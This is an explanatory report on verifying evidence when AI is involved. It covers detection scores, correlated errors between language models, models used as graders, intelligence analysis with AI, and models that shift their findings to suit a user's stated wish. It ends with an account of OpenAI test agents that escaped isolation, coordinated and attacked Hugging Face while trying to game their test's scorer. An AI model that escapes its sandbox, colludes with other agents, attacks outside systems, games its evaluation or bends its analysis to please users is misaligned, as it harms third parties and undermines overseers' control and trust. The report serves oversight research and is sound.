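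*Media Integrity and Authentication*, by Lavista Ferres, Poursabzi and colleagues, compares such records with fingerprints, which match a file against known files, and with invisible watermarks, which some AI image generators add to their output. In July 2026, a watermark helped expose a fake photograph of Senator Mitch McConnell on life support. A few days later, his office released a real photograph to end the speculation about his health, but no tool could prove it was genuine.

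If, for example, 40% of fake photographs carried a detectable watermark and no genuine ones did, finding a watermark would prove a photograph fake. Finding none would be only about 1.7 times as likely with a genuine photograph as with a fake. People who want to dismiss a real picture can exploit the weakness of this evidence, an advantage known as the "liar's dividend".

### Why a score of 70% is hard to use

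Reporters at the workshop said that a tool's 70% confidence that an image is not AI-generated did not help them. They and their readers want to know whether the image is genuine, and often nobody can explain how the tool produced its score.

A yes-or-no answer would be easier to use, but it would hide the uncertainty without reducing it. A reporter would learn more from knowing how often the tool gives such a score to genuine pictures and to fakes. Suppose it gives a score of about 70% to 35% of genuine pictures and 15% of fakes. The likelihood ratio in favour of a genuine picture is then about 2.3. The probability that the picture is genuine also depends on its source. If it comes from a news agency's own photographer and had a 99% chance of being genuine before the check, the score raises the probability to 99.6%. If it comes from an anonymous account during a war and had a 30% chance,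 the score raises the probability only to 50%.

Princeton CITP's *Newsroom Guide for Authentication and Verification in the AI Age* (2026) recommends using detection tools as part of a longer procedure, in which several tools give more confidence than one. How much more depends on whether the tools fail on the same pictures. Two detectors trained on the same kinds of fake could both miss a new kind, so their agreement would add little. A reporter would usually learn more from the photographer's other pictures of the scene or from a witness.

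## Agreement between AI models

A reader who doubts one assistant's answer can ask another, much as a reporter looks for a second source. Companies do the same on a larger scale when they have one language model check another's work or let several models vote. Agreement between two models is weaker evidence when the second is often wrong on the questions that the first gets wrong.

Suppose two models each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly. The table shows the results for 1,000 questions, first if the models' errors are independent, then if the second model also errs on an assumed 60% of the questions the first gets wrong.

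| | Both right | Only one right | Both wrong | Agreed answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 810 | 180 | 10 | 98.8% (810 of 820) |
| Second errs in 60% of the first's errors | 860 | 80 | 60 | 93.5% (860 of 920) |

The first model alone would be right 90% of the time, so related errors remove more than half of what the second could have added. Related errors also make the models agree more often, on 920 questions instead of 820. Disagreement with an independent second model would reveal 90 of the first model's 100 errors, but disagreement with this one reveals only 40.

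### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, and those of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. For each pair of models, the study measured how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions they both got wrong. On Helm, where every question has three wrong options, random choices would match a third of the time, but the models matched 60% of the time on average. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, they matched 42% of the time, against 13% by chance.

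This 60% measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, while the 60% in the example concerns how often both are wrong. Both figures matter when a question has more than two options. If the two models in the example faced four options and chose the same wrong one in 60% of their joint errors, they would agree on a wrong answer 36 times in 1,000. An agreed answer would be right 96% of the time.

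Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, combined the two quantities in one measure, called CAPA. CAPA counts only the agreement beyond what independent models of the same accuracy would show:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

A CAPA of 0 means two models agree no more than independent ones would, and the maximum is 1. In the yes-or-no example, the expected agreement is 82% and the observed agreement is 92%, so CAPA is 0.10 ÷ 0.18, or about 0.56. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to each option, so two models that are both almost undecided don't count as completely disagreeing, even if they favor different options.

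### Do stronger models err more alike?

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern after controlling for shared developers and, where they knew it, shared architecture.

Those models are now old, but Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found strongly related errors in newer ones. They asked models to judge which of two responses was better and calculated the correlation between the judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if two judges always err on the same items. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, the average was 0.56 on RewardBench, a general set of such comparisons. With that correlation and the models' accuracy of about 92%, when one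 judge errs, a second also errs roughly 60% of the time, so the example's assumption is realistic for these models on this task.

The last two columns below are calculated for two judges with the average accuracy and correlation of their group.

| Judges and task | Accuracy | Error correlation | Agreed answer right if errors were independent | Agreed answer right with this correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
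| Five small open models, RewardBench | 66% | 0.20 | 79% | 75% |
| Three Gemini models, RewardBench | 87% | 0.42 | 98% | 93% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok, RewardBench | 92% | 0.56 | 99% | 95% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok, safety comparisons | 71% | 0.60 | 86% | 75% |

Agreement between strong models is still better evidence than agreement between weak ones, because strong models are seldom wrong. But a second strong model adds less than a second weak one. On RewardBench, a second strong model raises the figure by 3 points out of a possible 7, while a second small model raises it by 9 out of a possible 13.

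Adding more models of the same kind doesn't help much. Hossain and colleagues estimate how many independent judges a group of *n* models is equivalent to with the formula *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × correlation). The three leading models are equivalent to 1.4 independent judges, and even a thousand models with a correlation of 0.56 would be equivalent to fewer than 1.8. But the estimate does not predict how accurate a vote will be. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the estimate from 1.9 to 3.8, yet the larger group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On the safety comparisons, the three models' vote was slightly less accurate than the average model.

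Some of the measured correlation may come from mistakes in the reference answers. When a reference answer is wrong, all the judges that get the question right are marked wrong together. Suppose two judges each err 5% of the time, independently of each other, and 4% of the reference answers are wrong. Each judge would appear to be about 91% accurate, and their errors would appear to have a correlation of 0.40. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random mistakes to the reference answers barely changed the correlation between their open models. But those models were wrong so often that a few bad reference answers would make little difference, so the result is weaker evidence about the leading models, which make fewer mistakes.

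A similar problem affects *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so each question's outcome is part of all three models' errors. Two forecasters who independently gave every event a probability of around 30% would both be far too low whenever an event happened and too high whenever it didn't. Their errors would be strongly correlated even though neither had any particular misconception.

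### One model checking another

Shared errors matter most when one model grades another. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge, without an answer key, whether other models' written answers were correct. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller model in its own family and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model had got more questions right in a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and the effect remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

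This is probably because a judge accepts a wrong answer it would have given itself. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that models adopt an outside error more readily if it matches a wrong answer they were already inclined to give. A model that checks another model's answer is therefore most likely to miss the errors they share.

Voting has the same weakness. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model reached 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but this doesn't show knowledge of the law, because on questions with four options, at least one of 15 random guesses would be right about as often.

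### Why the errors are alike

Having the same developer explains only a small part of why AI models make the same mistakes. In Kim and colleagues' data, two models from the same company matched on wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often on Hugging Face and 2 points more often on Helm. A shared base architecture added about 8 points on Hugging Face. Models of average accuracy that shared neither a developer nor an architecture still matched on wrong answers about 40% of the time on Hugging Face and 60% on Helm. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, compared with 0.40 among the Gemini models. Checking one assistant's answer with another company's assistant therefore seems to give little protection against shared errors.

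Shared training text is a plausible cause of agreement between models, since all the large developers draw on the public web. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) found that models from four companies erred in almost the same directions when asked the same questions about 300 writing systems, and attributes this to the web text they have in common. But the companies also use similar designs and methods of tuning models to be helpful, so the comparison can't separate these causes. Goel and colleagues found that the trend towards similar mistakes was stronger among models tuned to follow instructions, and that a different architecture might not be enough to avoid it.

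Developers also train models on the output of other models, which could pass on particular mistakes. Goel and colleagues compared models from different developers partly to exclude this influence, and still found the trend. Some influence could remain, because a developer can train on a rival's output. Kim and colleagues found that one pair of models, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two. Shared web text alone would be very unlikely to produce such a close match.

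Researchers could measure each cause by training otherwise identical models on the same text, on separate texts and on one another's output, then comparing their errors.

Models can also converge when there is no correct answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 metaphors about time from each of 25 models. Most called time a river, and a smaller group called it a weaver. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) compared the sentences that models and human readers picked out in 120 web documents. Two models from 2024 overlapped by 0.056 more than chance, about as much as two readers did, while two from 2026 overlapped by 0.178 more. This shows that agreement between models can grow for reasons other than truth, although the comparison doesn't measure errors.

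### Asking one model several times

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Asking repeatedly shows which answers are unstable, such as those Full Fact found right one day and wrong another. But repetition can't reveal a mistake the model makes every time.

Suppose a model always answers 85% of yes-or-no questions correctly, always gets 5% wrong and guesses at random on the other 10%. A single answer is right 90% of the time. If the model gives the same answer five times running, that answer is right about 94% of the time, because guesses usually vary over five tries. Asking a hundred times would raise this only to 94.4% (85 out of 90), because the model would still give the same wrong answer every time to 5% of the questions.

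Stable errors seem to be common on hard questions. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) examined models' repeated answers to GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and found that the most frequent answer was wrong in 42 to 60% of cases. The models tended to repeat the same wrong answer to particular questions. If every question had been equally hard and each attempt independent, the most frequent answer would have been wrong less than 1% of the time in most of the tests.

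*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) shows the same limit for numerical estimates. A model's separate estimates for a question all contained its average error on that question, and they were unrelated once that error was subtracted. Because of the shared error, 30 estimates from one model were typically worth only about 1.1 independent ones. Thirty from different models were worth about 1.65.

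### Several documents with one origin

An assistant that searches the web may find several pages that come from one report. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) searched 200,000 English news articles and found that at least 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet. Most of the copies it examined came from news agencies, papers with the same owner or syndicated articles.

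They then tested whether models treated copies as confirmation. The claims were about invented people, so the models had no prior information about whether the claims were true. The table shows the share of 80 false claims that each model accepted.

| Model | One report | Three identical copies from different outlets | The same copies, with a note that all reprint one story | Three differently worded reports |
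|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

A copy adds no evidence, so a model should accept a claim as often after seeing three copies of a report as after seeing one report. The acceptance rate rose sharply for the two smaller models, and telling them that the copies had one origin made no significant difference. The rise for Gemini 2.5 Pro was small enough to be due to chance. That model had accepted 64% of the false claims after a single report, but when told that the copies had one origin, it accepted no claims, not even true ones.

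Repeated text can also outweigh a better source. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models conflicting facts about invented people, places and organizations. The models generally preferred a government agency's version to a social media user's. When the user's version appeared twice, all 13 preferred it, even though both copies named the same user. When it appeared once but named two users, they still preferred the government's version. The models thus responded much more to repetition, which added no evidence, than to a second source, which might have added some. Telling the models to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original preference.

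Some newer models can weigh related reports almost perfectly if they are told exactly how the reports are related. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) tested models on problems with two sources and three reports from each. Every report had a 65% chance of being right. The prompt stated how strongly the errors of reports from one source were correlated, so the researchers could calculate the correct answer. The table shows how many independent reports three agreeing reports from one source are worth, and how much weight two of the models gave them.

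| Correlation within a source | Correct weight | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 1.70 | 2.64 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 1.27 | 2.18 |
| 1 | 1.00 | not reported | 2.91 |

GPT-6.1 Sol did as well as Opus 5.5. Haiku 5.5 counted three exact repetitions almost as three independent reports. The difference may be partly because the researchers let Opus reason before answering but turned reasoning off for Haiku.

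Shao and colleagues also tried telling the models to count each source only once. This rule is correct when a source's reports are exact copies, but when the reports had independent errors, it made the best models less accurate because they followed it and discarded useful evidence.

Real documents don't come with a stated correlation, and a model may recognize that two of them share an origin but still count them as independent evidence. In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026), GPT-5.5 could pick out which medical report came from a separate trial when asked directly. But when it had to weigh the evidence, it treated a second report from the same trial as independent corroboration. In a follow-up test, grouping the reports by trial removed the error.

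Removing copies before the model sees them also helps. In Metales and colleagues' simulations, showing models only one report from each detected group of copies reduced the share of copied lies they accepted by 10 to 24 percentage points. But the text-matching program used to detect copies found 92% of lightly edited reprints and none of the articles that a language model had reworded. A second program, which compared names and figures, caught most of the reworded articles but only 17% of those that journalists had adapted from a common source. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) explains that no program can be perfect, because a text can't show which history produced it if two different histories could have produced exactly the same text.

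### Looking outside the models

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) explains that voting among models still works well when their wrong answers differ, as they may on a problem with many possible numerical results, because the correct answer then gets the most votes. Voting can't expose an error that all the models agree on. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) proves more generally that if models all rely on the same limited representation of a problem, no statistic calculated from their outputs can distinguish a correct consensus from a wrong one.

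*Verification Pulses and the Cost of Escaping Wrong Consensus* (2026) describes an experiment in which models had to decide which of two values a record contained, using only three earlier reports that might be wrong. The researchers had chosen the true value at random, so neither general knowledge nor further discussion could reveal it. A separate verification step read the record itself.

For the swimming pool, the original record would be the minutes of the council meeting. Suppose two models agree that the pool will close and, as in the example, their answer has a 93.5% chance of being right. Suppose also that the minutes have a 95% chance of supporting that answer if it is right and a 5% chance if it is wrong. If errors in the minutes are independent of the models' errors, finding support there raises the probability that the answer is right to 99.6%. An assistant may help the reporter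 find the minutes, but she has to read them herself, because its summary could repeat the models' mistake.

A reporter can settle how much the council would save by calculating it from the figures in the budget, not those in the models' answers. Someone can check a claim that a computer program works by running the program on cases whose results are already known. If the model that wrote the program also wrote the test, passing it is weaker evidence, because both may contain the same misreading of the task. To establish what the council leader told the staff on Monday, the reporter needs a recording or someone who was in the room.

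## AI models as intelligence analysts

In April 2026 Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said the agency had used AI to produce an intelligence report with no human author. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) suggests it may be the first such report. The CIA and Britain's MI6 were already using AI in other ways in 2024.

Very little else about the report is public. The news accounts don't give its subject, the model that wrote it or the documents the model used. They also don't say whether the report was right, or whether an analyst checked it before anyone relied on it. Ellis's description would fit both a daily summary of ship movements and an assessment of whether a country is building a bomb. Even "without human involvement" is unclear, since somebody presumably decided to produce the report and gave the model access to the material. Several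 outlets carried the story, but they all relied on Ellis's remarks, so they count as one source. He was in a position to know, but he also had a reason to make the CIA look advanced, since he was arguing that it needs AI to stay ahead of China.

Ellis said that "AI co-workers" would be part of all the CIA's analytic platforms within two years, according to Semafor. *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, a Decoder article citing Politico, gives the timeline as "over the next few years". The assistants will help to draft assessments, verify findings and identify trends, while people continue to make the important decisions. *CIA to Embed AI Coworkers in Analyst Tools After First Machine-Written Report*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, adds that they will draft key judgments and check analysts' work against tradecraft standards. Ellis expects officers to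 oversee networks of AI agents in the longer term, according to *CIA Moves to Embed AI Across Intelligence Workflows*.

Intelligence analysts already use language models routinely for some of their work. The CIA's OSIRIS platform uses them to summarize large amounts of public material and answers analysts' questions through a chatbot, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It*.

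### What the rules require

Intelligence Community Standard 206-01, from December 2024, governs how analysts cite public and commercial information, including AI output. It supplements Directive 206, which tells analysts to cite the most original usable source. If an AI model summarizes ten newspaper articles, the analyst should therefore cite the articles. But if her judgment depends on something the model produced itself, such as a translation or a count of vehicles in satellite pictures, the model is one of her sources. The standard doesn't seem to cover a classified model that processes secret cables, but the general duty in Directive 206 would still apply.

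Directive 203 also requires analysts to describe what affects a source's quality. Citing only "AI model" is about as vague as citing "government sources" in a newspaper, so an analyst would need to say which documents the model had access to, how often its answers to similar questions had been correct, and how she had worded her request.

AI models make the directive's requirement to assess alternative hypotheses easier to meet, at least formally, because they can write a paragraph on any rival explanation in seconds. An assistant that checks drafts against the standards can confirm that such a paragraph is there, but it may not detect that the most important rival is missing, especially if the same model wrote the draft, because models tend to accept mistakes they would have made themselves.

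Someone also has to check the citations. Suppose a model writes a report with 40 sourced statements, and each has a 98% chance of matching its source. If the errors are independent, there is a 55% chance that at least one statement doesn't match. If exactly one doesn't, an analyst who checks ten of the 40 at random has a one-in-four chance of finding it. Checking all 40 would take much of the time the model was supposed to save, so an agency that wants reports without human authors has to decide how many of these errors it will accept.

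### Should tradecraft change?

In 2026 the CIA's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, published several articles on the use of AI in intelligence analysis. In one of them, *Software-Defined Intelligence*, former senior CIA analyst William Schlickenmaier argues that generative AI increases the pressure on agencies to transform how they work, and that if they don't change, they risk becoming obsolete before they notice. He proposes a new model of the whole craft of intelligence, with investments and policy changes to support it.

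The intelligence cycle is the traditional sequence of collecting, processing, analysing, writing and distributing information. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* similarly argues that this sequence belongs to a time when information was scarce, so using AI only to speed it up is inadequate. It also calls for an auditable log of each analysis, including the alternative hypotheses, which would preserve the most useful part of Heuer's procedure.

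Justin Edmondson, an analyst at the Office of Naval Intelligence, is more worried about the effect on judgment. In *Judgment Under Tempo*, he argues that platforms which reward speed and legibility gradually make it harder to understand a subject deeply or to hold back from a conclusion. He thinks nobody intends this and that it rarely causes immediate errors. If he is right, an agency could adopt AI, see no increase in mistakes for some time, and wrongly conclude that its analysts' judgment was unaffected.

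Martin, another contributor and a counterintelligence analyst who writes under a pen name, defines intelligence in *ai and expertise* as the delegation of decision-makers' "senses and sense-making" to an intelligence service. By this definition, an analyst who has a model read the reports for her is delegating a second time. The president then depends on her judgment of the model as well as of the evidence.

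These positions are partly compatible. The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform* also calls for modernized tradecraft, but argues that intelligence agencies should offer rigour where others compete on speed and scale. The harder disagreement is over whether speed was ever the main problem, and the Iraq case suggests it often was not. A model with access to the files might have detected that three reports on uranium from Niger relied on the same documents, or retrieved the notice about a fabricator that analysts had overlooked. But it could not have made the Germans produce Curveball for questioning, and a faster summary of existing reports would not have led the CIA to get the specifications of the Italian rocket.

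An agency could test Edmondson's concern by asking half its analysts, chosen at random, to write down their own judgment before opening the model's draft, and letting the others start from the draft. If the first group later proved more accurate, or thought of more hypotheses, the agency would know that starting from the draft had weakened the other group's analysis.

### Can models propose good hypotheses?

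In the experiments on ACH, the researchers supplied the hypotheses. The HypoArena benchmark, presented in *Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), tests whether models can supply their own. Its 988 cases come from research papers, company filings, reports on computer failures and official accident investigations, and none is an intelligence case.

Finished reports usually contain the answer, so the researchers had GPT-5.4 reconstruct what was known beforehand, leaving out the conclusions and any statement about causes. Another AI agent checked the reconstructions for anything that revealed the answer. Fifteen models then read each case and proposed hypotheses with supporting evidence. They gave one conjecture and a plan for testing it in the three scientific fields, but could give as many explanations as they liked in the other three.

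Another model, Seed-2.0-pro, acted as judge. It compared anonymous answers in pairs and chose the better one based on grounding in the facts, insight and, where relevant, the range of explanations covered. It judged every pair twice, reversing the order the second time to offset any preference for the first or second answer. The researchers converted the results into chess-style ratings that started at 1,500. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored almost the same, at about 1,650, followed by GPT-5.4. Kimi K2.5 came last at 1,290.

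The judge did not check whether a hypothesis was true. The researchers also entered a set of reference answers derived from the original documents, and the top three models beat it. This doesn't mean that they beat the accident investigators, because GPT-5.4, which prepared the reference answers for the accident cases, was instructed to avoid simply repeating the official cause. HypoArena therefore measures how good a list of explanations looks to the judge, not how often the list includes the real one.

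### When structured techniques helped

Each model then did the cases again with access to twelve structured analytic techniques adapted from a handbook that Heuer co-wrote. The techniques included ACH, brainstorming, devil's advocacy, and a "premortem", in which the analyst assumes that the leading hypothesis is wrong and looks for reasons why. Each model chose which techniques to use and in what order.

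The effect on a model's overall rating ranged from a gain of 88 points for Kimi K2.5 to a loss of 58 for Claude Opus 4.6. Nine models gained and six lost, and the average change was almost zero. The results by field, calculated from the published ratings and scores, show a clearer pattern.

| Field | Cases | Average change in rating | Models that improved, judged in pairs | Models that improved, scored singly |
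|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical science | 244 | −34 | 2 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| Social science | 163 | −25 | 4 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| Machine learning | 218 | −17 | 5 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| IT failures | 146 | +13 | 10 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| Financial analysis | 114 | +24 | 11 of 15 | 5 of 15 |
| Safety investigation | 103 | +38 | 12 of 15 | 8 of 15 |

In the paired comparisons, the techniques helped in all three fields where models could submit several explanations and hurt in all three where they submitted one. This makes sense, since several of the techniques are designed to widen a list of explanations. But the two groups of fields also differ in their material, so the number of explanations may not be the reason. The gains also may not come from the techniques themselves. A model that works through several steps thinks more before it answers, and the researchers did not test whether thinking for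 equally long without the techniques would help as much. One model, Kimi K2.5, also accounts for a large part of the improvement. Without it, the average gain in financial analysis falls from 24 points to 11.

The last column of the table is a stronger reason for caution. The same judge also scored each answer on its own, from 1 to 5, using the same criteria. On these scores, the techniques helped only two of the fifteen models with IT failures and five with financial analysis. Kimi K2.5's financial answers gained 207 rating points in the paired comparisons, while their average score fell from 4.01 to 3.73. Zhong and colleagues prefer the comparisons because nearly all the single scores are near the top of the scale, which makes small differences hard to see. That is a fair reason not to give much weight to a change of 0.05, but it doesn't explain why a model would improve so much on one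 measure and clearly get worse on the other.

The researchers found that models using the techniques sometimes thought of several plausible explanations but left most of them out of the final answer. An analyst who received only the answer would not know that the model had considered them. An agency could reduce this problem by keeping the intermediate lists.

The experiment provides little evidence about ACH in particular, because the results don't separate its effects from those of the other techniques. The version available to the models also ranked hypotheses by their inconsistencies with the evidence, which is unreliable.

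### What a model as judge leaves uncertain

Zhong and colleagues checked the judge against human experts, who made 1,500 comparisons in three of the fields. They measured how closely the judge's ranking of models agreed with the experts' using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. Tau was 0.97 in financial analysis and 0.85 in social science, but only 0.53 in biomedicine. The experts did not judge accident investigations, where the techniques seemed to help most. Because the check compares rankings of models, it doesn't show whether experts would have preferred the answers written with the techniques.

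A second AI judge, MiMo-v2-pro, produced a very similar ranking with the same top three, but the two judges agreed on only 66% of individual comparisons, each of which could be a win for either side or a tie. A ranking can be stable despite this because it averages thousands of verdicts. An agency that asks a model which of two draft reports is better gets a single verdict, which another model might well reverse. Averaging also won't remove a preference for a certain style of answer if both judges share it.

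The judge's instructions may also penalize the hypotheses that intelligence analysts most often neglect. The judge was told to prefer a few well-grounded hypotheses to many loose ones, and to treat naming anything absent from the case file as speculation. This is sensible for most accidents, but a competent deceiver leaves little evidence of deception in the file. An answer that followed Heuer's advice to keep unproven hypotheses might therefore lose to a tidier one that left deception out.

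### Requests that lean one way

Analysts sometimes work for people who have already decided what they want to hear. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, tested how models respond to such a preference. They gave fourteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI an invented set of hospital prices and asked how a merger had affected them. The data covered 50 hospitals over five years, 18 of which had merged. Because the researchers had generated the data, they knew the right answer. By the end of the period, the merger had raised prices by about 7 to 10% in three departments and had no effect in three others, for an average increase of 4.17% across all six. Because prices rose gradually, a competent analysis that averaged over the whole period after the merger would find an increase of about 2%.

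Each model received three versions of a request. The neutral version asked it to determine whether hospitals raise prices after a merger. The second began "I want to show that hospitals raise prices", and the third asked it to show that they did not. The data were the same every time. Most models answered each version 30 times, but the Gemini models answered 15 times because they cost much more to run. The researchers repeated the experiment with the hospitals relabelled as shops, bringing the total to 2,160 answers. GPT-5.2 extracted the conclusions without being told which model or request had produced them, and a research assistant who checked 46 answers mostly agreed with its results.

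Among the best-performing models, asking for a result that showed an increase generally raised the estimate, and asking for one that showed no increase moved it towards zero. The second effect was especially strong for Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4. Allen and Peterson measure the shift as a proportion of the neutral estimate, so a model that estimates an average increase of 2% when asked neutrally and 0.5% when asked to show no increase has shifted by 75%. They present the sizes of the shifts in charts and do not list a figure for each model.

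By this measure, the models that were most accurate under the neutral request tended to shift the most. Allen and Peterson suggest that a more capable model can find more ways to analyse the data and is better at inferring which answer the user wants, so it can more easily produce that answer. They warn that an organization that chooses the most accurate model on a benchmark may get one whose conclusions are easier to sway.

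The choice of measure may exaggerate this trade-off. The true effect was small, so an accurate model starts from a small number, and any given change is a large proportion of it. A drop of 1.5 percentage points is a 75% shift for a model that began at 2%, but only a 10% shift for one that wrongly began at 15%. Allen and Peterson also scored each analysis out of nine for its methods and results, and again the best models lost the most under pressure, but models that started with low scores had less room to fall. The pattern also rests on only fourteen models, and their makers have since released newer ones. The finding that leading models shift at all is much better supported than the claim that their ability causes the shift.

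Allen and Peterson argue that a helpful model could present its findings sympathetically, add caveats or suggest other analyses without changing its estimate. This answers the objection that the models did as they were told, and were no more dishonest than a lawyer who argues a case on request. Their answer is convincing where the user will treat the estimate as a finding. To distinguish advocacy from a changed assessment, they could have asked each model, after its analysis, for its best estimate of the true effect.

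The reason for the shift hardly matters to someone reading the result. Suppose that a model asked neutrally reports no price increase 90% of the time when there was none, and 20% of the time when there was one. A report of no increase then has a likelihood ratio of 4.5 in favour of no increase. If a request that leans towards no increase changes these figures to 95% and 70%, the ratio falls to about 1.4. The same report would be much stronger evidence if the user had asked the model to show an increase. Readers therefore need to know the wording of the request, which a citation that gives only the model's name omits.

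As a simple check, Allen and Peterson propose requesting the same analysis three times, with wording that is neutral, favours the hypothesis or opposes it. This is much easier with a model than with a human analyst, who would remember the earlier requests. If the answers differ, the evidence did not determine them. If they agree, the model may still have made the same mistake all three times.

### Keeping the analyst as judge

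GroundWork, a research system from Utrecht University, Tufts University and the Stevens Institute of Technology, is based on the principle that people should decide whether to accept what a model proposes. Vink, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe how a model first breaks a set of documents into claims, evidence, the assumptions that connect them, and objections, each linked to the passage it came from. The analyst then builds an argument from these pieces in a shared workspace. The model can suggest additions, but they become part of the argument only if the analyst accepts them.

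The system compares rival claims in a matrix based on Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). The model marks whether each item of evidence supports or opposes each claim, and the items that best distinguish the claims come first. The analyst can overrule any mark or set an item aside to see whether the conclusion holds without it, as in the sixth step of Heuer's method. When a change makes an earlier AI summary out of date, the system labels the summary as outdated.

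The researchers demonstrate this with the question of whether the United States can close its gap in the supply of rare-earth magnets within five years. The imagined analyst uses five public assessments, including two from Congress's audit office. Most of the evidence describes America's dependence on China and its lack of processing capacity. These facts are true whether or not the gap will close in time, so they don't help the analyst choose between the two answers. The analyst records this as the main finding and lists the milestones in building new capacity that would change it. A summary of the same documents could easily have made the pessimistic answer look well supported.

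In another example, a researcher has sixteen pieces of evidence that a redesigned cancer drug helps patients, and four against. Colouring them by document shows that twelve of the sixteen come from four studies in mice, so counting the supporting items would have misled her. The system makes the shared origin visible, but she still has to look for it and decide how much it matters.

The evidence that GroundWork improves anyone's judgment is very limited. The researchers wrote the examples themselves and showed the system to only four people, all from their own professional networks: a data analyst, a business executive, a lawyer and an immunologist. None was an intelligence analyst. Each saw a demonstration and gave reactions in one session of about an hour. The researchers did not compare GroundWork with an ordinary chatbot or with reading the documents unaided, and they did not measure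 whether participants reached better conclusions. Vink and colleagues acknowledge these limits and describe the study as formative.

The participants identified two problems. First, knowing whether an item supports a claim doesn't tell an expert how much weight it deserves. The lawyer wanted to know which court had decided a case and how recently, and the immunologist wanted to know whether a paper had passed peer review. Second, a model that organizes the documents takes over work that people learn from. The data analyst said of this work, "It is also my way of learning to understand those documents."

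Requiring approval also protects the analyst only from mistakes she can see. If the model overlooks a paragraph when it first breaks up the documents, she gets no suggestion to reject. A busy analyst may accept most of the suggestions she does see. The researchers could measure both problems by planting a decisive sentence in one document and a false suggestion in the workspace, then recording how many analysts find the sentence and how many reject the suggestion.

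## Explaining why AI agents attacked Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could break into software. It ran them as agents, programs that use tools to work on tasks independently, and meant to isolate them from the internet and one another. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents. On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page report, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

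The investigators agree that the agents were trying to pass their test, but differ over what the agents were looking for at Hugging Face. Here, an agent's motive means the goal that best explains and predicts its actions, whether or not the agent feels anything. METR and Redwood could study motive in an unusual way, by reading the reasoning the agents wrote before they acted.

### Stealing the answers or studying the scorer

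In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the security writer Schneier (2026) quotes Hugging Face, which believed the whole intrusion was an attempt to steal the test's solutions instead of working them out. Fortune (2026) had also reported in July that the agents were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reached a different conclusion in the METR and Redwood report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer (the program that marked the test) worked.

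Each task in the test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent has to use to retrieve a secret string, or "flag". Greenblatt (2026) says that within four hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without using the flaw. But they had also read the paper describing ExploitGym, and wrongly inferred that the scorer would read the record of their work and fail any agent that had got the flag another way. OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the agents could have passed without attacking anybody.

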